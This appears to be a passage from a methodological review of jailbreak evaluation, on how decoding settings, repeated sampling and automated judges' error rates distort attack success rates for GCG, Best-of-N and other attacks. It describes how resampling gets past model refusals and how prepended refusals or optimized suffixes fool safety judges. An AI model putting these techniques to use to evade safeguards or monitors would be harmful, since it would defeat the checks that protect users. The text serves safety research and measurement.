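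Suppose a model has three plausible first words for its response to a harmful request. "I" would start a refusal, while "Sure" and "Here" would start a harmful answer.

| Temperature | "I" | "Sure" | "Here" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 0.8% | 0.05% |
| 1 | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 2 | 69% | 21% | 10% |

The chance of a harmful opening rises from under 1% to 31%. But a real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of other tokens, and a high temperature makes those more likely too. If 30,000 unsuitable tokens evenly shared 0.1% of the probability at temperature 1, they would share about 80% at temperature 2. Real probabilities are less even, so the effect is weaker, but it is why text turns into nonsense at high temperatures.

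Top-k and top-p remove unlikely tokens before the software draws one. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens and scales up their probabilities so they sum to 100%, so k = 1 is greedy decoding. Top-p keeps the fewest top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example at temperature 1, p = 0.9 leaves only "I", while p = 0.95 leaves "I" with 92% and "Sure" with 8%.

### 392 answers against one

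Chouldechova and colleagues traced how Huang and colleagues produced the two figures. For GCG, Huang and colleagues ran 500 steps per request and generated one answer with the final suffix. For their own attack, they generated eight answers under each of 49 decoding settings, or 392 answers. A scoring model picked the most harmful-looking answer, and a judge fine-tuned from BERT, a small language model, classified it as a success or failure.

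The 31% therefore estimates how often a single answer is harmful, and the 89% estimates how often at least one of 392 answers is harmful. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%.

Huang and colleagues' judge, too, saw only one answer per request, but the scoring model had chosen that answer from all 392. They had trained the scoring model in the same way as the judge, on similar data. When Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment, the ASR was only modestly lower when the scoring model chose the answer than when the judge checked every answer. They suggest giving GCG the same number of chances by testing 392 of the 500 suffixes from its search.

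The 89% still describes a real risk, since anyone running an open model can generate 392 answers. Doing so also takes little computation. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* that one GCG step on Llama 3.1 8B takes as much computation as generating about 92 answers of 256 tokens each. At that rate, generating 392 answers takes about as much computation as four of GCG's 500 steps. Generation exploitation might therefore outperform GCG if both used equal computation, but in the published results the two attacks differ in both computation and number of answers.

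### Two conditions for comparing rates

Chouldechova and colleagues propose two conditions that together are sufficient for a meaningful comparison of ASRs: the two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing ("conceptual coherence"), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately ("measurement validity").

Comparing a success rate based on one answer per request with one based on 392 violates conceptual coherence. Chouldechova and colleagues liken it to comparing two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. More data would not help. A significance test would not reveal the problem either, because on 100 requests the gap between 89% and 31% is about ten standard errors and would count as significant.

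Inconsistent terms make such mistakes easy to miss. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), who compared 17 jailbreak methods, use "Top-1" for the share of requests on which at least one version of an attack succeeds. In *GPTFuzzer*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024) use the same term for the success rate of the single best template. If one template succeeds on half of the requests and another succeeds on the other half, the "Top-1" score is 100% by Chu's definition and 50% by Yu's.

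Measurement validity requires that the requests really are harmful and that the judge is accurate enough. The judge's errors must also affect both sides equally. If a model's true rate of harmful answers is α, the expected one-shot ASR is

TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α),

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and FPR the share of harmless answers that it flags by mistake. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models that both have a true rate of 50% and a judge that is right about 80% of each model's answers. The ASR is nevertheless 60% for one model and 46% for the other. This happens if the judge's TPR and FPR are 90% and 30% for the first model's answers but 76% and 16% for the second's. Equal overall accuracy is therefore not enough.

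### The average stays flat while the any-of-49 rate climbs

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested whether the decoding settings themselves matter. They sent the 100 requests in Huang's MaliciousInstruct set to Llama 2 Chat 7B and 13B, using the same 49 settings plus temperatures of 1.5 and 2. Under each setting they generated 49 answers per request, about 250,000 in total per model, and scored them with Huang's judge. They could calculate both a one-shot ASR and an any-of-49 ASR from the same answers.

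On the 13B model, the one-shot ASR stayed near 20% under all settings except the highest temperatures, but the any-of-49 ASR rose with temperature, k and p. Chance is unlikely to explain the flat one-shot rate, because each figure averages 4,900 answers and has a standard deviation below 1 point on a fixed set of requests. On the 7B model, the one-shot ASR rose more clearly with temperature, so the settings can affect single answers too.

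The two rates diverge because a higher temperature spreads success across more requests. At low temperatures, most requests succeed either almost always or almost never. As the temperature rises, many of the easy requests succeed less often, but more of the hard ones gain a small chance of success, so the average stays roughly the same.

Suppose a model at a low temperature always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80. The one-shot ASR and the any-of-49 ASR are both 20%. At a higher temperature, it complies with each of the 20 requests 80% of the time and each of the other 80 requests 5% of the time. The one-shot ASR still averages 20%, since 20 × 0.8 + 80 × 0.05 = 20. But each of those 80 requests now has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^49) of succeeding at least once in 49 tries, so the any-of-49 ASR is about 94%.

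Beyer and colleagues found the same pattern with a newer model and different requests. They sent the first 100 HarmBench requests to Llama 3.1 8B without any attack and scored the answers with StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge.

| Temperature | 1 answer | 10 answers | 100 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12% | 31% | 44% | 61% |
| 1.0 | 12% | 31% | 56% | 71% |

The two temperatures have the same ASR as each other at one answer and at ten, and differ only with more tries. Across all their experiments, Beyer and colleagues also found no significant difference between the success rates of greedy decoding (16.4%) and a single random answer (14.1%, p = 0.063).

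Generation exploitation thus needs both varied answers and many tries. Under greedy decoding, all 49 tries produce nearly the same answer, and under most other settings a single try on the 13B model succeeds about one time in five. The rerun's single-answer results for the 13B model mostly contradict Huang and colleagues' conclusion that some decoding settings make models more vulnerable.

### Resampling as a baseline for other attacks

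If repeated tries help this much, an attack that uses many of them should have to beat plain resampling. Chu and colleagues gave each of their 17 methods about 50 tries per request but reported the ASR of the unaltered requests for only a single try. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the unaltered requests had an ASR of 31%, and most of the methods scored below 60%. The best method, Andriushchenko and colleagues' handwritten template with random search, reached 88%.

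Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 unaltered requests to the same model 50 times each at temperature 2. For 83% of the requests, at least one of the 50 attempts was judged successful. This suggests that plain resampling may do about as well as the best of the 17 methods, though the figures are not strictly comparable because they used Huang's judge instead of Chu's.

Many of the requests are not very harmful, which is one reason to doubt that the model really gave harmful answers to 83% of harmful requests. One request is for tips on using adult dating apps, and another is about the subscription model of adult websites. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's usage policy and found that answering would clearly break the policy for only one, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

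The high temperature is the other reason. When Beyer and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers per request from Llama 3.1 8B, the ASR peaked near temperature 1 and dropped sharply above it because the text became incoherent. Differences in the two studies' models, requests or judges could explain the disagreement. But a judge that misclassifies nonsense as harmful would also inflate the ASR at temperature 2. Huang and colleagues had already had to filter out answers that their judge flagged even though they contained only a marker for unknown text or for the end of the answer. A person could read some of the temperature-2 answers to determine how much of the 83% is real.

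The case for a resampling baseline doesn't depend on the exact figure. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend one for every new attack that reports an any-of-K score. They suggest Best-of-N, which also alters the request at random, as a tougher baseline.

### More answers after a suffix search

Attackers can also combine a search with repeated sampling. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG for 250 steps on each of the first 100 HarmBench requests, then sampled answers at temperature 0.7 and scored them, again with StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge. On Llama 3.1 8B, the ASR was 32% with one answer per request and 65% with 50. Elsewhere in the paper, they report 37% and 79% for what appears to be the same setup and don't explain the difference.

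Going from one answer to 50 added about 0.2% to the computation, since generating 50 answers takes about half as much as a single GCG step. The gain remained after the researchers corrected for false positives. The chance of success per answer must have varied widely between requests and been close to zero for many, because 50 answers succeeded on only 65% of requests. If every request had had the same 32% chance per answer, 50 answers would have succeeded on practically all of them.

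The size of the gain depends on the model. Two models in the table have defenses. One uses circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's internal activations when it begins to produce harmful text. The other, the "deeply aligned" model, was trained to return to a refusal even after it has started to comply.

| Target | GCG, 1 answer | GCG, 50 answers | REINFORCE-GCG, 1 answer | REINFORCE-GCG, 50 answers |
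|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 73% | 37% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 65% | 37% | 68% |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 3% | 12% | 4% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B, deeply aligned | 6% | 37% | 12% | 54% |

Beyer and colleagues point out that Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 when GCG gets one answer and less safe when it gets 50. But with only 100 requests, neither gap is large enough to rule out chance. The results for REINFORCE-GCG, a version of GCG that learns from a judge's scores, are better evidence. The two models tie at 37% with one answer, but Gemma is 16 points worse with 50, a gap of more than two standard errors. Depending on the number of answers, the deeply aligned Llama 2 has an ASR of 6%, which suggests that its defense works well, or 37%, which does not.

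Sampling more answers per request can also change which attack looks better. Beyer and colleagues replaced GCG's usual target phrase with the goal of making the answer's first token as unpredictable as possible. On Llama 3.1 8B, this version did worse than the usual one with one answer per request (29% compared with 37%) but slightly better with 50 (84% compared with 79%). These differences are small for a sample of 100 requests. The new goal had a clearer lead after only five steps, at 64% compared with 46% with 50 answers per request.

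Some attacks may succeed mostly because they make many tries. Beyer and colleagues tested the prompt from each step of five attacks separately and compared it with the first step's prompt. Only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently found better prompts over time. AutoDAN, which evolves handwritten jailbreaks, and BEAST, which builds a readable suffix word by word, each clearly improved their prompts on only one of the four models. On two of the models, AutoDAN's handwritten prompts already worked so well that they left little room for improvement.

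Even GCG worked mainly by making refusals rarer. On most models, the share of non-refusals that were harmful hardly changed during the search. This could be because GCG's usual objective rewards only an agreeable opening. But REINFORCE-GCG, which rewards harmful content directly, showed the same pattern, and Beyer and colleagues have no explanation for that.

### Predicting a thousand tries from a hundred

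Testing thousands of answers per request takes a lot of compute, so it would help to predict the ASR from fewer. The obvious method is to estimate each request's chance of success per try, p, from n tries and calculate its chance of succeeding at least once in N tries as 1 − (1 − p)^N. This tends to underestimate the ASR for large N, because a request that fails in all 100 tries, for example, has an estimated p of zero, and the formula then predicts that it will never succeed.

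Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, propose a method called SABER. It assumes that the chances of success across requests follow a beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Depending on these, the curve can pile up near 0, near 1, at both ends or in the middle. SABER also assumes that tries at the same request are independent. The expected share of requests still unbroken after N tries is then

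E[(1 − p)^N] = Γ(α+β)·Γ(β+N) / [Γ(β)·Γ(α+β+N)] ≈ C·N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and C does not depend on N. Feng and colleagues estimate α from the number of successes per request and start from the share that n tries left unbroken:

unbroken after N = (unbroken after n) × (n/N)^α.

With α = 0.37, for example, making ten times as many tries multiplies the unbroken share by 10^(−0.37), or about 0.43. If 25% of the requests are unbroken after 100 tries, about 11% should remain unbroken after 1,000. When α is small, the unbroken share falls slowly because many requests have a near-zero chance of being broken on any one try.

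Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks, two target models and two judges. They made 10,000 tries per request for each of the 12 combinations, then used 100 of those tries to predict the ASR at 1,000. SABER's predictions were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points, and the obvious method's by 12. The table shows four combinations, all with HarmBench's classifier as the judge. ADV-LLM is a model trained to write suffixes, Jailbreak-R1 is one trained to rewrite requests, and the random edits come from Best-of-N.

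| Attack | Target | Measured ASR, 1,000 tries | SABER, from 100 tries | Obvious method, from 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1-mini | 75.2% | 74.3% | 63.4% |
| Random edits | GPT-4.1-mini | 92.6% | 89.4% | 77.2% |
| Random edits | Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6% | 96.4% | 81.1% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 98.7% | 96.4% | 86.5% |

The attacks in the first two rows also swap ranks as the number of tries grows. ADV-LLM has the higher one-shot ASR on GPT-4.1-mini, about 27% against 15% according to the fitted curves, but the random edits overtake it by the 15th try. The random edits have an α of 0.37, compared with 0.16 for ADV-LLM.

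The beta distribution passed statistical tests of fit for nine of the 12 combinations, was marginal for one and failed for two. In the poorly fitting cases, Feng and colleagues found too many requests with success rates near 0 or 1. SABER's predictions were still fairly good in those cases. The worst fit was for Jailbreak-R1 on Llama 3.1 with HarmBench's classifier, where SABER missed by 2.3 points. The largest error, 6 points, came from the random edits on GPT-4.1-mini with a different judge. Most of the remaining errors were underestimates.

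A more basic problem is that some requests may never succeed, for instance because a filter always blocks them. A beta distribution gives every request some chance of success, so the predicted ASR approaches 100% as tries increase. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a share π of requests has no chance of success, so the ASR levels off at 1 − π.

A small number of tries cannot show which version is right. If a request fails 100 times in a row, its chance of success could be anywhere from zero to about 3%, and at 3% it would almost certainly succeed within 1,000 tries. SABER therefore relies on an assumed shape for the curve. That shape worked well for predictions up to 1,000 tries, even when they were based on only 50, but Feng and colleagues did not test larger numbers. For ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini, the formula predicts that the share of requests still unbroken will fall from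 25% after 1,000 tries to 17% after 10,000. If most of the remaining requests can't be broken, the share will stay near 25%.

SABER also assumes that tries are independent. This fits attacks that start fresh each time, but not PAIR or Crescendo, where each try builds on earlier ones.

### Requests that change sides

A single answer also doesn't reliably show how a model treats a particular request. Larsen compared each model's answers to the 876 plain requests across all 20 combinations of four temperatures and five seeds. The label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model.

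Part of this variation is between refusals and partial answers. The average share of requests whose label changed fell from 25% to 18% when partial answers were counted as compliance, and to 11% when they were counted as refusals. The number of answers also matters, because a request has more chances to change label in 20 answers than in five. The 18% to 28% are therefore not directly comparable with the 5% to 12% that Larsen found across five seeds under greedy decoding.

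Labels changed most often at temperature 1, but the models complied least often there, in 3% of answers. Larsen suggests that less coherent answers may explain the low rate. A safety test that reports only the average compliance rate would not show how often labels change.

Some types of request were unstable more often than others. A request counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. On Llama 3.1 8B, with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, 89% of the requests for copyrighted text were unstable, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm. Test sets with many copyright requests, such as HarmBench, may therefore give less repeatable results.

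Larsen also estimated how many queries an attacker would need. When a model fully complied at least once in 20 answers, the median number of queries until the first full compliance was two. But this happened in only 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, or 13%. In the other 87%, none of the 20 answers fully complied, so the number of further tries needed can't be determined from this data.

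### Why answers vary at temperature 0

Greedy decoding often gives different answers to the same prompt, even though it involves no random draw, because computers round numbers and the rounded result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token may then differ.

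Many engineers blamed the variation in a model's answers on GPUs, which do many calculations at once and may finish them in a different order each time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by Thinking Machines, argues that the main cause is instead the changing load on the server (quoted in Willison, 2025). To save time, a server processes several users' prompts together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect how the computer splits up its sums. A user's answer may therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The same can happen on processors other than GPUs.

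Researchers who run models on their own machines have similar problems. Chouldechova and colleagues set k to 1, which should amount to greedy decoding, but sometimes got different answers to the same request. For example, the model wrote "people's behavior" in one answer and "people's thoughts and behaviors" in another. As a result, some requests succeeded in only some of the 49 supposedly identical runs. They suspect that splitting the model across several GPUs while using a 16-bit number format caused the differences.

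Software can cause much larger differences. *AdversariaLLM* compares greedy answers generated in batches with greedy answers generated one prompt at a time. When the prompts in a batch had different lengths, the standard function in Hugging Face's library reproduced only 19% of Llama 3.1 8B's 256-token answers exactly. A corrected function reproduced 71%. The deviations were larger than rounding would explain, so much of the mismatch probably came from how the standard function handled prompts of unequal length.

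The size of the problem varied between models. With the standard function, R2D2's answers usually differed from the first token, while the corrected function kept them identical for about 110 tokens on average. For Phi-3 Mini, the standard function did slightly better. The comparison covers only the text of the answers, and different texts often get the same label. In Larsen's test, Llama 3.1 produced more than one text for some requests at temperature 0, but most of those requests still kept a single label.

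Greedy decoding is still much more repeatable than random sampling. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen found that a single answer's label matched the majority label of five answers for 98.7% of requests at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. But a repeatable answer is little evidence of what other answers users may get at a higher temperature.

### The length of the answer

The limit on answer length is another generation setting that can change the ASR. Mazeika and colleagues found that the ASR falls as the target model writes more tokens. This seems odd, because adding text to a harmful answer should not make it harmless.

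Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge is the cause, because its error rate may depend on the length of the text. For example, a model might agree to a request in its first sentence and then refuse or write something useless. A judge that sees only the opening may count this as a success, while a judge that sees the whole answer does not. In that case, the longer limit gives the more accurate score.

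A short limit can also hide harm if the model begins with a long introduction and the software cuts it off before the dangerous part. Using the same limit for every model removes one difference between tests, but the judge may still be less accurate for models that take longer to reach the harmful content. Feng and colleagues used different limits, 300 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B and 500 for GPT-4.1-mini, so answer length could explain part of any difference between the two models in their results.

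## Five million answers and 6,642 human labels: how far the judge moves the score

A judge can miss a harmful answer or flag a harmless one. The effect of these errors on the attack success rate depends on how often each occurs and how often the attack really works.

### From error rates to a score

Suppose an attack produces 1,000 answers and 50 of them are harmful, a true rate of 5%. A judge with a true positive rate (TPR) of 90% flags 45 of the 50. If its false positive rate (FPR) is 5%, it also flags about 48 of the 950 harmless answers. The ASR is then about 9%, nearly twice the true rate, and more than half of the reported successes are false. The calculation follows the formula given earlier:

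expected ASR = TPR·a + FPR·(1 − a),

where a is the true rate.

When an attack rarely works, almost all the answers are harmless, so the judge's false alarms outnumber the successes it misses. The judge in the example overstates every true rate below one third and understates every rate above it. Even a model that never complies would have an expected ASR of 5%.

The formula is equivalent to FPR + (TPR − FPR)·a. A judge with the same error rates on two models should therefore rank them correctly, but it shrinks the gap between them. The judges in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* missed 16.4% of harmful answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. With these error rates, two systems that gave harmful answers 10% and 20% of the time would score about 42% and 47%. MLCommons warns against treating its absolute rates as precise, but considers the judges stable enough to grade systems against a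 fixed reference. Such grading is reliable only if the judges' error rates are similar for all systems.

In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, two equally safe models scored 46% and 60% because the judge made a different mix of errors on each. It made 20 errors per 100 answers on both models, with 12 missed harms and 8 false alarms for the first, and 5 missed harms and 15 false alarms for the second. Testing more requests would only make the false 14-point gap look more certain.

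These calculations assume one answer per request. According to *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, if an attack gets K answers per request and the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers, the judge marks a never-broken request as broken with probability 1 − (1 − f)^K. With f = 1% and K = 100, this is the 63% mentioned earlier. If an attack truly broke 5 of 100 requests, about 60 of the other 95 would also count as broken, and the ASR would be about 65%.

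To keep the rate of such false successes below 5% over 100 tries, a judge could mislabel at most about one in 2,000 harmless answers. Over the 10,000 tries that Best-of-N may use, it could mislabel at most about one in 195,000. But the formula assumes that errors are independent. A judge that always gives the same text the same label makes no new errors on repeated refusals, so the real inflation may be smaller.

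### Eight judges on the same answers

Real error rates vary widely between judges. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight judges to the same 2,080 answers from Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct. They used all 520 AdvBench requests and two attacks, with one answer per request for each model and attack. One attack was a short GCG search of 100 steps. The other, refusal-direction ablation, removes a pattern in the model's activations that is linked to refusing.

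The first author labeled the 1,040 GCG answers without seeing the judges' verdicts and found 48 harmful, or 4.6%. The table shows six of the judges.

| Judge | Harmful answers found, of 48 | Harmless answers flagged, of 992 | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 5.6% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o, rating harm from 1 to 5 | 32 | 16 | 4.6% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 39 | 8 | 4.5% |
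| Refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 6.3% |

GPT-4o's ratings gave exactly the same rate as the human labels, even though they missed a third of the harmful answers. The 16 misses happened to cancel out 16 false alarms, and the two may not balance for another model or attack.

Accuracy is also a poor measure of a judge when most answers are refusals. The HarmBench classifier labeled 97% of the answers correctly but missed 44% of the harmful ones. A judge that labeled every answer harmless would have been 95% accurate.

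The choice of judge could also change which model looked safer. By the human labels, GCG succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 2 and 5.0% of requests to Llama 3, with no clear difference between them. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% and 1.9%, while OpenAI Moderation gave 3.5% and 7.7%. Only the OpenAI Moderation gap remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

The HarmBench classifier's lower score for Llama 3 came mostly from misinformation it failed to flag, such as fake reviews. OpenAI Moderation, which received the answer but not the request, flagged 32 Llama 3 answers that contained refusal phrases, mostly replies to requests about bombs or weapons.

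Some disagreements are about what counts as harm. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, but the HarmBench classifier treated it as parody. Wan and colleagues' labeling rule counted instructions for a serious crime as harmful even if they would not work, but counted fake news as harmful only if it could cause harm. A different rule or a second annotator would have changed the error rates in the table.

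Many researchers do not state such a rule. Of 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. The cut-off also affects the ASR, which fell from 4.6% to 1.3% when Wan and colleagues counted only GPT-4o's top rating of 5 as a success, instead of 3 or more.

Large differences remained no matter which judge scored the answers. All eight judges rated refusal-direction ablation at least 58 percentage points above GCG on each model.

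### Gaps that depend on the attack and the model

Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges, the HarmBench classifier and StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge, on a much larger scale. They ran ten attacks on 25 models with the 300 HarmBench requests that do not concern copyright, and had both judges score all 5,269,564 answers. A request counted as broken if the judge flagged any of its answers. StrongREJECT's judge consistently gave lower ASRs, as expected from its stricter definition of success.

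The gap between the judges depended on what they were scoring, with biases of up to 25 points for particular attacks and up to 24 points across models. It varied even among four models derived from the same Mistral 7B. A constant gap would have left most comparisons intact, but this one could change them. Beyer and colleagues had no human labels for these answers, so they could not tell which judge was more accurate. The any-of-K scoring probably widened the gaps, because each further answer gave the more lenient judge another chance to flag something.

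A published comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the 313 StrongREJECT requests had human labels as well as automated scores. From a chart of the automated scores, Beyer and colleagues estimated an ASR of 12.5% for o1 and 21.1% for Claude, a highly significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). Human reviewers put the rates at 8% and 10%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.38).

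The formula implies that the judge flagged at least about 12% of Claude's harmless answers and 5% of o1's, even if it missed no harmful ones. Most of o1's apparent safety advantage in the automated scores came from the judge.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. The attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues scored 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a GPT judge.

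Companies that test their own systems can run into the same problem. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, studied Garak, a widely used program that sends a model many kinds of prepared attack and reports an ASR for each. Most of its built-in judges look for keywords or text patterns. Erez and colleagues had Grok-4.1 also judge the answers from three models. The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six.

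They also report that scores can vary by up to 33 points in either direction. This margin of uncertainty is the rate at which GPT-5.2 disagreed with Grok when it judged the answers again, not a shift they observed in the scores. If two judges disagree on 33% of answers, their ASRs can differ by anything from zero, if the disagreements cancel out, to 33 points, if they all go in the same direction.

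In the 22 unstable categories, Garak's own judges agreed with GPT-5.2 on 72% of answers, and Grok agreed with it on 89%. GPT-5.2 is also fallible, though it matched a human annotator on 93% of 200 answers. Garak's rules still did better than Grok in four categories, so replacing every rule with a language model is not the best policy.

### What people found in flagged answers

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected 6,642 human labels to find out how reliable judges are under attack. They tested four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on 100 HarmBench requests, using plain resampling, GCG, REINFORCE-GCG, PAIR and Best-of-N as attacks.

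StrongREJECT's fine-tuned judge scored the answers first, and people read only those with a score above 0.5. They rated each one from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, full compliance. Ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful, even if the instructions would not have worked. The researchers labeled 2,370 answers themselves and paid outside annotators to label the rest. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the annotators' assignments, the two groups agreed on 95%.

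Human labelers found only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful, so the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that really are harmful, was about 22% in this collection. It could be much higher or lower with a different mix of attacks and models. The paper prints 78% for the harmful answers and 22% for the harmless ones. These percentages appear to be swapped, because the paper also says that the number of answers falls from the harmless end of the scale to the harmful end.

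Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these answers, chosen so that each combination of attack and model had equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones, which means guessing would be right half the time. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's.

A different cut-off would not have helped much. The judge JailJudge scored a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B above a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

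The comparison with a coin flip applies only to a difficult subset. StrongREJECT had already removed most of the clear refusals, which other judges would usually have labeled correctly too. Suppose a judge labels 900 clear refusals correctly and 100 difficult answers at random. Its accuracy is 95% overall but only 50% on the difficult answers. Filtering with StrongREJECT also favors answers that it mislabeled, and similar judges may well mislabel them too.

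Schwinn's accuracy figures therefore can't go into the formula for the expected ASR, which needs error rates over all the answers an attack produces. The study also can't be used to estimate how much harm the first judge missed, because nobody read the answers it passed as safe. But the precision of the flagged answers matters directly, since every reported success is a flagged answer.

To estimate the effect on published scores, Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision for that attack. For example, an attack with an ASR of 90% and a precision of 20% would drop to 18%, while one with an ASR of 60% and a precision of 60% would drop only to 36%. In one comparison, Best-of-N went from the highest ASR to the lowest. It is especially vulnerable to the judge's false positives because it makes thousands of attempts and counts as successful if the judge flags just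 one.

This does not invalidate the 78% that Hughes and colleagues reported for Best-of-N on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because people reviewed the answers their judge flagged.

### Several flagged answers per request

Multiplying by precision lowers the score too much when a request has several flagged answers, since only one of them needs to be harmful. If each flagged answer is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of m is harmful is 1 − (1 − p)^m. At a precision of 22%, that chance is 22% for one flagged answer, 71% for five and 92% for ten. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

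The judge's errors are probably not independent either. A judge that mistakes one parody for fake news will probably make the same mistake on similar answers to the same request, so ten flags may be little better evidence than one. The extra answers are most useful if a person reads them until they find a harmful one.

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) applies a correction of this kind but warns that the result is not a guaranteed lower bound, because precision may differ between requests and errors may be correlated. In one test, the judge flagged only 65 answers, so people could label all of them. The ASR was 36.7% with StrongREJECT and 11.7% with the human labels.

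### When the judge misses harm

Correcting for precision removes false alarms but doesn't account for harmful answers the judge missed. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) compared the HarmBench classifier with three general language models prompted to act as judges. The test used 596 answers from HarmBench's validation set, each labeled by three people. Gao's published precision and detection rates imply that 270 of the answers (45%) were harmful, and they also imply the ASRs in the table.

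| Judge | Harmful answers found | Harmless answers flagged | ASR | ASR × precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 53% | 44% |
| Phi-3.5 Mini | 65% | 13% | 36% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17% | 1% | 8% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 6% | 1% | 3% | 3% |

The same answers have an ASR between 3% and 53%, depending on the judge. The classifier overcounts and the three prompted models undercount. Multiplying each score by the judge's precision brings the classifier's score close to the true 45%, but moves Phi's further away and barely changes the other two.

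Gao recommends dedicated classifiers over prompted models, but the evidence is limited. The prompted models were small, and Gao did not tune their instructions. In the test by Wan and colleagues, GPT-4o with written criteria found 39 of 48 harmful answers, while the HarmBench classifier found 27.

A judge's error rates also vary between studies. The HarmBench classifier flagged 0.6% of harmless answers in Wan's test, 16% in Gao's and 26.8% in the test by Chao and colleagues, whose sample included 100 harmless requests. Error rates from another study are therefore a poor basis for correcting a score.

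Gao also tested whether harmless additions to an answer could change a verdict. Putting one refusal sentence before the harmful text reversed between 39% and 88% of the prompted models' correct detections, but only 0.4% of the classifier's. A target model that apologizes and then complies could therefore look much safer than it is. With access to the classifier's weights, however, Gao used GCG to find suffixes that made it label 21 of 30 harmful answers as safe. An attack that optimizes a judge's score, as REINFORCE-GCG does, could exploit the opposite error by finding harmless answers that the judge labels as harmful, which would count as false successes.

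### Solving for the true rate

If both error rates are known, the formula for the expected ASR can be solved for the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the first example, an ASR of 9.25% gives (9.25 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 5%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, with a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the error rates.

That uncertainty can be large. If researchers estimate the 5% FPR from 100 harmless answers, the sampling error in that estimate alone gives the corrected rate a margin of about 5 points either way, so the interval runs from roughly 0% to 10%. The margin grows as the judge gets worse, because the formula divides by TPR − FPR. If the judge is no better than chance, that difference is zero and no correction is possible.

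The TPR is even harder to estimate when harmful answers are rare. In Wan's data, a random sample of 100 answers would contain only about five harmful ones. Labeling flagged and unflagged answers separately helps with precision, but finding the harmful answers the judge missed may still take hundreds of labels.

*ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether AI agents stay within the limits of an assignment, uses the corrected rate only to check how much judge error could matter. Its main results are the violations that software can verify and an estimate that adds the judge's uncorrected verdicts to these.

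Another method, prediction-powered inference, adjusts the judge's average score over all answers by adding the average difference between human and judge scores on a labeled sample. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested it on simulated and real judge data. When there was no real difference, the corrected tests found one about 5% of the time, as intended. Tests on uncorrected scores did so far more often under several kinds of judge bias.

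All of these corrections assume the human labels are correct. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that annotators' mistakes carry over into the judge's estimated error rates. In Gao's study, two annotators checked 80 answers that still contained the harmful text and disagreed on five. In two of those five, the opening refusal had misled one annotator, as it had misled the judges.

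### Human checks for each attack and model

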